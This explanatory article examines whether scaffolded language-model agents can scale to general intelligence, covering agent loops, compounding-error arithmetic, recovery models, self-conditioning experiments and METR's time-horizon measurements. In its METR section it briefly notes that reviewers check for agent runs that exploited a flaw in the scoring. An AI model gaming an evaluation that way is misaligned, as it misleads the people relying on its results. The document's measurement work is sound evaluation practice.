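# Error correction, its cost, and whether scaffolded language-model agents can reach general intelligence

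## The question: can chains of unreliable model calls be made to scale?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates text in response, such as an answer, a summary or computer code. One response is enough for a short job, but for longer work, such as fixing a bug in a large program, engineers wrap the model in ordinary code that sends it one request after another, stores the results and passes them on. This code is called the scaffold (some engineers call it a harness), and the whole system is called a scaffolded agent. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are commercial examples.

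Any single response can be wrong, and later responses build on earlier ones, so a long chain needs error correction, a way to catch or outvote mistakes. This takes more requests, money and time, and the dispute is over how much. If these demands stay modest as tasks lengthen, scaffolded agents could in principle take on work of any length, but if they grow too steeply, there is a limit to how long a task the agents can complete.

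### Calls, scaffolds and steps

A call is one request to a model together with its response. Software converts the prompt in the request into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model generates new tokens one after another, and software turns them back into text. Providers charge for both input and output tokens. In the simplest example in *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's documentation for programmers who build on its Claude models, a greeting takes 12 input tokens and the reply takes 6 output tokens. In another example, the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single visible letter, but Anthropic charges for 32 output tokens because the model also generates reasoning before the answer.

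A call does not change the model, so by default a program must resend the whole conversation each time it continues one with Claude, though Anthropic has a beta feature that keeps the conversation on its servers for a few minutes. Each model also has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that one call can use. A call on its own cannot retrieve earlier work, open a file or run a program.

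A scaffold supplies what is missing, usually with a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The scaffold sends the prompt, and the model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when a response contains no tool request. One user instruction can lead to hundreds of tool uses, each of which lengthens the prompt, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute once the prompt passes a certain length. Other scaffolds keep notes in a database and fetch the relevant ones, or divide the work among several models, an arrangement that the June 2023 essay *Scaffolded LLMs* calls "multi-core".

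*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this picture as a machine with six parts: a model, an active context, a persistent memory, tools, verifiers and a controller. The use of each resource is counted. To separate the scaffold from the model, one rule lets the controller copy, move and store pieces of task content, but requires every new piece to come from the input, from a constant fixed in advance, or from a counted call to the model or a tool. The scaffold therefore cannot add insight without a counted call, and can only affect how well the model's work is used.

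A small real bug shows the loop in action. It comes from *SWE-rebench* (2025), a collection of software faults for testing agents. A plotting function in a Python library computes an electrical quantity with a formula that divides by 1 − y. Just before the division, the code should nudge any y equal to 1 by a trillionth, to avoid dividing by zero. It tests x instead of y, and so the nudge lands in the wrong place. The agent receives the bug report, a copy of the code and instructions to write a script that reproduces the fault, edit the source, and run the script again. *Lita* (2025) reprints a similar list of instructions for mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold, which adds a rule that every response must contain exactly one action. Under that rule a clean run could take seven calls:

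1. Search the code for the name of the function.
2. Print the lines around it.
3. Write and run a script that sets y to 1 and triggers the fault.
4. Change x to y in the two faulty lines.
5. Run the script again.
6. Try some unusual values of y.
7. Submit the fix.

A step is the smallest decision in a task that can be right or wrong, and the per-step error rate is the probability that a single uncorrected attempt at a step is wrong. A call can contain more than one step. Call 4 above contains at least two, one for each line, and the script in call 3 contains several. A wasted call is not always an error. For example, a search that finds nothing uses up a call but does no other harm. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses a definition in which an error must change the state of the task, be wrong given the evidence the agent had at that moment, and contribute to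 the failure.

Errors also differ in whether a later call can correct them. A typing mistake in call 4 is recoverable, because the script in call 5 will crash and another call can fix the line. A wrong fix becomes fatal at call 7, because mini-SWE-agent's submit command ends the run. To catch a wrong fix before then, the agent needs a checker, which is anything that accepts or rejects an answer, such as a test suite, a proof assistant, another model or a person. Here the agent has its own script and whatever tests the project already contains. The instructions printed in *Socratic-SWE* (2026) show that it never sees the hidden tests that decide its score. If the script in call 3 tests the wrong thing, it will pass a wrong fix.

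Researchers count these units in conflicting ways, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026) measures "interaction steps" by the number of calls. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) counts turns, each of which is one call that may run several tools, while a turn in Bolin's sense covers everything between a user's message and the final reply. Long runs are now ordinary by any of these counts. In *LoLBench* (2026), a set of 100 long programming tasks, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 166 turns per task and one built on Kimi K3 averaged 240. One coding session in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) took more than a thousand agent steps and included 27 messages from a simulated user.

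The designer of a scaffold chooses how many steps to put in each call. Zhao and colleagues built 100 chains of sixteen mathematics problems in which each answer feeds the next. They used 30 chains to settle their methods and forecasts, then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the other 70 in several ways. With the whole chain in a single call, the model reached the right final answer on 65 of the 70 and read 1,311 input tokens per chain. With one problem per call, only the necessary earlier results passed along, and an accept-or-reject check added, it solved all 70 and read 3,217 input tokens per chain. When the scaffold instead sent the full history with every call and ran no check, the model solved 67 and read 35,124. The experiment shows that sixteen steps can fit in one call, but the largest difference in accuracy was only five chains out of 70, so the results are better evidence about input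 tokens than about reliability.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) made at least three model calls for every move of a puzzle with more than a million moves, and finished it without a mistake. They sampled several answers for each move and kept the one that led the others by a set number of votes, a procedure called voting.

### Millidge's natural-language computer

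In April 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge's essay *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers* pointed out that the agents people were then building had the layout of a von Neumann machine, the standard design of a digital computer, in which a processor works on data held in memory. The language model is the processor, the prompt is the fast working memory, an external database is the disk, and plug-ins that reach the outside world are the drivers. The scaffold is the program. This machine operates on strings of text instead of bits.

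Millidge proposed a unit called the natural-language operation, which is one model call that does one piece of work, and suggested about 100 generated tokens as a rough size. At the time, GPT-4 performed around one such operation a second, while an ordinary processor executes billions of instructions a second, though summarising a page is much more work than adding two numbers. One reader objected that a prompt is less like a processor's main memory than its registers, the few slots wired directly to the computing unit, and that a token holds 13 to 17 bits, not one. Millidge granted that the parallel with memory was uncertain and that tokens were probably the wrong measure, but neither concession affects what he wrote about reliability.

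Processor instructions chain well because each has an exact specification and almost never fails. Millidge argued that natural-language operations lack these properties, using the example of summarising a text. Summarising is unreliable, since the quality varies widely between models and prompts. It is also underspecified, because a text has many acceptable summaries and nobody can say which is best, or even what "best" would mean. Finally, it is non-deterministic, as the same prompt can yield different outputs even at the setting that should remove all randomness. Millidge attributed this to how graphics chips carry out arithmetic.

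These defects matter because software consists of layers. A programmer can write one line that triggers thousands of instructions only because the instructions below can be trusted. Without that trust, Millidge wrote, "you are always fighting against chaotic divergence". He proposed to fix the problem partly with better models and prompts, and partly with "heavy layers of error correction". Hardware engineers have long used codes that repair flipped bits. He suggested, without offering a design, that language models would need "semantic" error-correcting codes, able to repair the meaning of an output, before anyone could join long sequences of operations into a coherent whole.

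Error correction is harder to design for model calls than for bits. The simplest code for bits stores each bit three times and takes the majority. This works because a bit has only two possible values, so copies are easy to compare, and because a fault that flips one copy seldom flips another. Two good summaries of the same report may share hardly a sentence, so a program cannot count matching copies. A model may also make the same mistake every time on a given step, and voting does not remove such correlated errors. The puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues chose avoids the comparison problem, because two moves either match exactly or do not. For answers in free text, they suggest that another model could judge whether two versions mean the same, but that model would also make errors.

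Non-determinism is the only one of the three defects that error correction can use. It makes debugging harder because the same input can give different outputs, but voting depends on that variation. If the model returned the same answer every time, a second sample would add nothing.

### The argument for a limit

The case that error correction caps what scaffolded agents can do comes down to five premises. The wording and numbering are a reconstruction made here, and Millidge supplies its core:

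1. Every call has an error rate above zero.
2. General intelligence requires work made of very many dependent steps.
3. Uncorrected errors drive the success rate towards zero as the number of steps grows.
4. Correcting errors uses extra resources.
5. The cost of correction outgrows the resources available.

If all five premises hold, scaffolded agents cannot reach general intelligence by chaining calls. Premises 1, 3 and 4 restate his remarks on unreliability, divergence and heavy layers of correction. He did not draw this conclusion, and he wrote about such machines with considerable optimism.

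Premise 1 is hard to deny, but error rates vary widely. *MatClaw* (2026), which describes an agent that writes code for materials science, reports that the underlying model got between 5% and 30% of questions about software libraries wrong when it could not look up their source code. Meyerson and colleagues measured an error rate on the order of one in a thousand for single puzzle moves, using a small, cheap model, as long as its responses stayed short. An error rate above zero is not an obstacle by itself. Bits flip in ordinary computers too, and engineers correct these errors with so little overhead that users can ignore them.

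Premise 3 follows from arithmetic if errors are independent and every error is fatal. With a 1% failure rate per step, an agent completes 100 steps about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proves that distortion need only grow in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially, but the proof requires periodic verification, bounded contexts and stable tools. Because verification is a form of correction, the result doesn't contradict premise 3. It bears instead on what correction can achieve and what resources it requires.

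How much premise 2 claims depends on the definition of general intelligence, which here means the ability to do nearly all the cognitive work that skilled people do, including long and unfamiliar projects. If the definition required only good answers to questions from every field, a single call might meet it, and premise 2 would be false. Including long projects makes premise 2 much easier to accept, so part of its plausibility comes from the definition. Meyerson and colleagues argue from the scale of organised human work, citing the iPhone, whose supply chain they say draws on tangible contributions from about a billion people.

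Even so, the definition does not specify how many dependent steps an agent must complete without a chance to correct mistakes. Skilled people make mistakes throughout a long project and fix most of them, and an agent that did the same would meet the definition. Meyerson and colleagues concede that many real tasks would survive a handful of errors, and say they chose a puzzle that tolerates none in order to expose every kind of error. The definition also covers "unfamiliar" projects, where dividing the project into steps is part of the work. The method Meyerson and colleagues use starts from a task that somebody has already divided. In 2023 some people expected scaffolds alone to bring models to general intelligence quickly. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, reports that this had not happened and that the limits of the approach are unknown.

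Most of the weight rests on premise 5. A convenient measure is the error-correction overhead: the resources an agent spends on a task with correction, divided by what one uncorrected pass would use. If every step takes at least three votes, the overhead is at least three. A constant overhead of three, or of thirty, would be a nuisance and no more. What matters is whether it grows with the length of the task, how fast, and against what budget. (Millidge himself forecast that spending on single training runs would reach a ceiling within five to ten years.)

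"Outgrows the resources available" can mean several things, and the conclusion is correspondingly strong or weak.

The strongest form of the conclusion is that some of the necessary work is impossible, however much is spent. This would follow if no method could correct certain errors, for example because the model makes the same mistake in every sample and no checker could catch it. Spending more would then only produce more copies of the wrong answer. A single success on the kind of work in dispute would refute this claim, but solving puzzles would not show that other kinds of work are possible.

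A more moderate version accepts that the work is possible but holds that its cost grows exponentially with the length of the task. Suppose an agent can do 100 steps for $10. If the cost is proportional to length, 2,000 steps cost $200. If it doubles with every further 100 steps, they cost about $5.2 million, and a tenfold increase in the budget buys only about 330 more steps. Testing this version requires measurements at several lengths, or mathematics whose assumptions match the task. Meyerson and colleagues derive both outcomes from one model of voting. Cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps when each call handles a single step, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps assigned to each call.

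The agent's costs could also grow at a manageable rate and still exceed the wages of people who could do the same job. This would limit the agent's use more than its ability, and the limit would shift with the price of tokens. In *LoLBench*, the agent built on Claude Opus 5 resolved 14 of the 100 tasks at an average of $15.30 per attempt, or about $109 per task resolved, including the cost of failures. Few programmers would implement a written proposal of some 5,000 words for $109, so the price of an attempt is not what limits the agent on this benchmark. It failed to resolve the other 86 tasks, and the average cost per attempt doesn't show whether spending more on checks and retries would have resolved them.

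## How errors compound along a chain of steps

Premise 3, that uncorrected errors drive the success rate towards zero, rests on a calculation. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before it, and one error makes the whole task fail. The agent then completes two steps with probability p × p, and all n with probability pⁿ.

| Success rate per step (p) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
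|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |

Whether an agent finishes a chain of steps depends almost entirely on the error rate per step multiplied by the number of steps. When that product is 1, the agent finishes about 37% of the time, and when it is 10, less than once in 20,000 attempts. Meyerson and colleagues measured an error rate of roughly one in a thousand for single puzzle moves. At that rate, an uncorrected run of a million moves would succeed with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁵.

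The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the number of steps. With per-step accuracy p, the success rate falls to s after ln s / ln p steps. For a 50% success rate, this is roughly 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate, so halving the error rate about doubles the feasible chain. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% extends the chain from about 7 steps to 14, raising it from 99% to 99.5% extends the chain from 69 to 138, and raising it from 99.9% to 99.95% extends the chain from 693 to 1,386. These gains in accuracy shrink from 5 percentage points to 0.5 to 0.05. The last would barely change the score on a test of single questions, so progress can appear to slow while the feasible length of a task keeps doubling.

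### LeCun's version and its assumptions

The best-known use of the formula concerns text rather than agents. Language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate each token from the tokens before it. In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, brought a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" to a debate at New York University. He let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers, so that an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is pⁿ with tokens in place of steps. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his condition, "assuming independence of errors", and his verdict, "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In a thread that the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* preserves, LeCun added that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem, and that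 a solution would have to give up autoregressive generation.

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) separates three assumptions in this calculation: errors are independent, e is the same at every position, and no error can be undone.

The assumption that errors are independent matters least. The chance that a whole text is correct always equals the product of the chances that each token is right, given that all the earlier ones were. If that conditional error rate never drops below some fixed level above zero, the product shrinks exponentially whether or not errors are independent. Dependence helps only when it lets the rate fall. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks carry no risk of error and the other half carry a 2% risk at every step. The average risk on the first step is 1%, as in the top row of the table, but after 1,000 steps the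 agent has completed half of its tasks, instead of the 0.004% expected from a constant 1% risk, because practically all the surviving runs are the safe ones. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether generated text might instead correct itself and gravitate towards the truth.

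The assumption of a constant error rate is more important, and there are reasons to doubt it in both directions. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that errors concentrate in a few key tokens that the text's coherence depends on. Grammar and the accumulating context nearly determine the other tokens, so their error rate tends to zero. If k of the n tokens are key, the chance of a correct text is roughly (1 − a)ᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where a is the error rate on key tokens and b is the far lower rate on the rest. The paper assumes that k grows more slowly than n. A text of 10,000 tokens with 100 key ones, a 1% error rate on those and no errors elsewhere would be correct 37% of the time.

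This could explain how models write long texts that hold together, but it gives less reason to expect them to be reliable on long tasks. A step is by definition a decision that can be wrong, so steps are more like key tokens than like tokens in general. A project with ten times as many decisions has about ten times as many chances to go wrong. The error rate per step can also rise as the task gets longer, as Sinha and colleagues found in the experiments described below.

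Whether an error can be undone depends on what counts as leaving the set of correct answers. A text can contain a wrong line, then a remark that the line is wrong, then the right answer. If e covers every wrong token, the formula understates the chance of a correct answer, because some texts recover in this way. If e covers only tokens after which no continuation can be correct, then errors cannot be undone by definition, but e is much smaller than the rate at which a model writes something false, and ordinary error rates can't be used to estimate it. A commenter in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes the related objection that text can drift away from the patterns of the training data without becoming incoherent or untrue.

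The assumption is even weaker for an agent, because a scaffold can discard a bad response and call the model again. Miranda suggests checking outputs with a strict checker, such as the proof assistant Lean, and plotting success against length to see whether (1 − e)ⁿ or a process with some chance of recovery fits better. The post includes no results from this test.

### *Faith and Fate*, and what later models changed

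Two months after LeCun's debate, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested for compounding in *Faith and Fate*. They gave GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 three kinds of problem: multiplying long numbers, working out which resident owns which pet in logic puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to make the largest sum without taking two neighbours. On all three, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. The researchers also trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications, after which it was almost perfect on the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones.

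Dziri and colleagues traced the errors by having the models write out their working and comparing each intermediate result with the correct one. A model computing 7 × 49 makes a local error if it writes 7 × 9 = 64. If it then carries the 6 properly and arrives at 344, the final result contains a propagation error, because the later operations were right but their input was wrong. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones, which is consistent with models managing single steps but failing to chain them. However, 82.3% of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications came with at least one mistake in the working. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had memorised the answers rather than corrected their mistakes.

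They also proved a version of the compounding argument that allows for recovery. Suppose a model applies the same operation again and again, errs with probability ε each time, and has a probability of at most c of getting from a wrong intermediate result back to the right one. Let sₙ be the chance that the result is right after n rounds. It can be right because it was right before and the model did not err, or because it was wrong and the model recovered, which gives

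sₙ ≤ (1 − ε) × sₙ₋₁ + c × (1 − sₙ₋₁).

As n grows, this upper bound approaches c/(c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assumed that c is far smaller than ε, since in their problems a wrong number leads back to the right one only by coincidence. The proof is sound, but the limit is close to zero only because of this assumption.

Later models can complete longer chains of operations because they reason at length before they answer. In 2025 Sinha and colleagues asked large models to look up numbers and add them. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six of these operations in one response when they answered directly, while DeepSeek-R1, a version of V3 that reasons first, handled more than 100. In 2023 Dziri and colleagues had concluded from their own tests of written working that instructions to proceed step by step could not solve the problem of compounding errors. That conclusion now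 looks wrong for chains of simple arithmetic, but the two teams used different tasks, and R1's result does not show how well it would do on the earlier ones.

### When an agent can repair its errors

In *Faith and Fate* recovery is an accident. An agent that runs tests or rereads its work recovers on purpose, and the same mathematics then gives a very different answer. Picture an agent that is always in one of two conditions, on course or in error. If it is on course, it goes wrong at the next step with probability e, and if it is in error, it repairs the error with probability r. Let x be the long-run share of time it spends in error. The flow into error, (1 − x) × e, must equal the flow out of it, x × r, and therefore

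x = e/(e + r).

The share of time on course is r/(e + r), which is the limit in *Faith and Fate* with r in place of c.

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the agent spends about 5% of its time in error. A run of 1,000 steps contains nine or ten mistakes on average, each lasting about five steps, and the agent ends the run on course about 95% of the time. If every error were fatal, its chance of ending on course would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. When the agent can recover, a longer run doesn't lower its chance of ending on course, because the proportion of time it spends in error levels off within about twenty steps. The overhead is about one wasted step in twenty however long the task is, plus whatever the agent spends on looking for errors. If real agents behaved like this, premise 5 would fail.

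The result depends heavily on r, the probability per step that the agent repairs an error. If r is 0.01, the agent spends half its time in error, and if r is 0.001, it spends 91% of its time in error.

It also depends on every error being repairable, and some are not. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) describes a database agent that deletes the backup before it has finished transferring the data. In one of the paper's logs, an agent saves a list of files to disk, sees nothing on the screen because the output went into the file, and concludes that no files exist. It then submits 0 as its answer, after which it can no longer fix a mistake that had been easy to fix.

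Suppose that one error in a hundred is fatal and the agent can repair the rest as before. Each step on course then carries a fatal risk of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The chance that the agent is on course at the end becomes:

| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every error fatal | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| No error fatal | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
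| One error in 100 fatal | 94% | 87% | 37% | 0.007% |

If an agent repairs 99% of its errors, its success rate still decays exponentially with the number of steps, but about a hundred times more slowly. On long tasks, the rate of fatal errors, meaning those the agent fails to repair, therefore matters more than the total error rate. An agent that errs on one step in a hundred and repairs 99% of its errors will outlast one that errs on one step in a thousand and repairs none. Premise 3 therefore holds in a narrower form. If the rate of fatal errors per step stays fixed, the success rate falls towards zero as tasks get longer, however rare those errors are. A task ten times as long requires a fatal error rate ten times lower to keep the same chance of success.

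The calculation treats e and r as constants. If one mistake makes the next more likely, or if mistakes become harder to repair the longer they go uncorrected, an agent will do worse than the figures in the table.

### Models that follow their own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, contains the most direct test of whether e stays constant. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that is hard only because it is long. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of a hundred common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn is one call, in which the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the total. One lookup with its addition is a step. The words determine what to do next and the dictionary is in the prompt, so the model needs no plan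 or outside knowledge, and any failure is a failure of execution.

The first experiment used one word per turn and did not let the models reason before answering. Sinha and colleagues ran seven open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and three from Google's Gemma 3 family, a hundred times each. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would take 69 turns to reach that point, while one averaging about 95.5% per turn would reach it by turn 15. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, although they differed little on the first turn. When Sinha and colleagues tested lookups and additions separately, the models did each almost perfectly over long runs, but they had difficulty keeping track of the total while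 doing both.

They also measured the accuracy of each turn separately, counting an update as correct if it followed from the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong. An earlier mistake therefore could not lower later scores just by carrying over into the total. Accuracy still declined over successive turns. Two possible causes were the growing length of the prompt and the mistakes in it.

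To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was below its starting level, so length alone reduced it somewhat. This drop was smaller in larger models, and the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), were nearly perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the worse models of all sizes did on the next turn. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to models learning in training to continue a text in the most likely way, since the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

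Self-conditioning cannot reduce the chance of a flawless run, because until the first mistake the history contains no mistakes for the model to imitate. The early collapse of Qwen3-32B must therefore have other causes, such as the growing prompt or the difficulty of keeping track of the total. But self-conditioning does harm recovery. After one mistake, the agent's error rate rises instead of returning to its old level, so the two-condition picture with fixed e and r is too optimistic.

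Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. These models were trained with rewards for correct results, which may weaken their tendency to continue the pattern in their history, and the software deletes earlier reasoning from the history, so the model considers each turn without it. Gemma 3 models that were asked to reason, and had step-by-step working in their histories, still followed their earlier mistakes. Telling Gemma 3 to recheck the total on every turn helped at first, but the extra text soon filled its context window. Qwen3's thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the recheck.

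A scaffold can also address the problem by keeping old turns out of the prompt. When Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma 3 only the most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. This works because the latest total contains everything the next step needs, which is not true of most projects. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the newer GPT-6 Astra also did slightly better without the full history, but the shorter prompts came with a check that may account for the difference.

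A further experiment let the models reason first, put the whole task into one turn, and searched for the largest number of steps that each model could complete at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the basic formula applied to GPT-5, its result would correspond to about one error in 9,750 steps, counting only errors that remained after any corrections it made while reasoning. Cost limited these tests to between 20 and 50 runs per model. A model could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with products of small matrices, which have to be worked out in order. The pattern was similar. No model could multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but most could go much further with it.

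The evidence so far comes from an artificial task with one right answer per turn. For more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They estimate that about 20% of failures in GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) resemble self-conditioning. These estimates are judgements about descriptions of failures, and nobody altered the agents' histories to test whether the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

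### Mistakes that stay in the working state

An agent's mistakes also survive outside the prompt, in the files, tables and notes it creates. Wang and colleagues call this "history error accumulation" and give the example of an agent analysing a database. Early on, the agent builds an intermediate table but fails to filter out deleted records. Every later calculation uses that table, so the results agree with one another but are all too high. Erasing the conversation would not help, because the fault is in the data. The agent must find the missing filter and redo everything that depends on the table, which takes more work with each step that passes.

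To find out how often agents fail in this and other ways, Wang and colleagues took short tasks that agents could already solve and lengthened them, either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. The tasks covered websites, operating-system commands, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. Agents built on GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet produced 3,132 runs, of which 1,137 succeeded and 1,995 failed. On the robot tasks, the success rate of the GPT-5 agents fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41% at the next, a steeper drop than one would expect if each added subtask failed independently at the original rate. (One chart in the paper attaches the same failure counts to the older GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the versions are in some doubt.)

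A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories. On a trial set of 40 runs, its labels agreed closely with a human expert's, with a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two human experts agreed less closely with each other, at 0.61. Planning errors were the largest category for both models, at 64.9% of the GPT failures and 46.5% of the Claude failures. History error accumulation made up 0.1% of the operating-system failures, which works out to a single run, and did not appear in the other three domains.

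Taken at face value, that count contradicts the estimates of 20% to 48% by Sinha and colleagues. The way failures were labelled probably explains much of the gap. Wang and colleagues' rules for labelling their example failures classify each one by its nearest cause at the turning point, so a bad plan that an agent then follows for thirty steps counts as a planning error, whereas Sinha and colleagues were looking for what happens over those thirty steps. Wang and colleagues argue that planning errors often come early, spread through later actions and can turn a repairable mistake into an irreversible failure. Their logs contain examples of this, but their category counts do not measure it.

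Neither study gives a value for r. In their main measure, Sinha and colleagues count a run as failed at its first mistake, even if the model later corrects it. Wang and colleagues classified only the runs that ended in failure, so they did not examine runs in which an agent corrected an error and finished the task.

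## How success falls as tasks get longer

If an agent makes fatal errors at a fixed rate, its success rate should fall exponentially as tasks get longer. The best-known data for testing this on realistic work come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. It runs AI agents on tasks that take people from under a minute to more than eight hours. In 2025 Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argued that METR's results fit an exponential fall. He changed his mind in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton reanalysed the data and found that agents seem to become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Agents that recover from their mistakes might produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

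### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, and the agent may work much faster.

The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each task must be a coherent unit of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which every fix exposes another fault. The long tasks therefore contain the dependent steps that the argument for a limit concerns.

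To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt it, and averages the times of those who succeed. The professionals start with no knowledge of the project, as a new employee would, so someone already familiar with it might need much less time. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an estimate.

METR then places a model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each task, within a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check for runs that exploited a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% to 0%, to the results:

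success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)ᵇ).

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, which is T₅₀ / 4^(1/b). Both horizons thus depend on the shape METR chose for the curve.

### Recent values and their reliability

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number estimated to take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR (2026) used this version, called Time Horizon 1.1, to publish new estimates for 14 models, including the first five in the table. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR employee.

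| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

(The January values predate a correction that METR made to its fitting procedure in March.)

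The horizon's measured growth rate depends on the start date. In the January data, the horizon doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. The 196-day figure relies on older estimates for the earliest models.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because the suite had few tasks left that the model could not do. Without enough failures on long tasks, the data cannot put a firm upper bound on an agent's horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes a METR researcher on the result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The human times for the longest tasks are also weakly supported, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos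 Preview to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Larger figures in circulation are extrapolations. Ramez Naam's essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) describes one by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, who converted an Anthropic capability index into time horizons and got 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available.

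On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, and the article gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot. Models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

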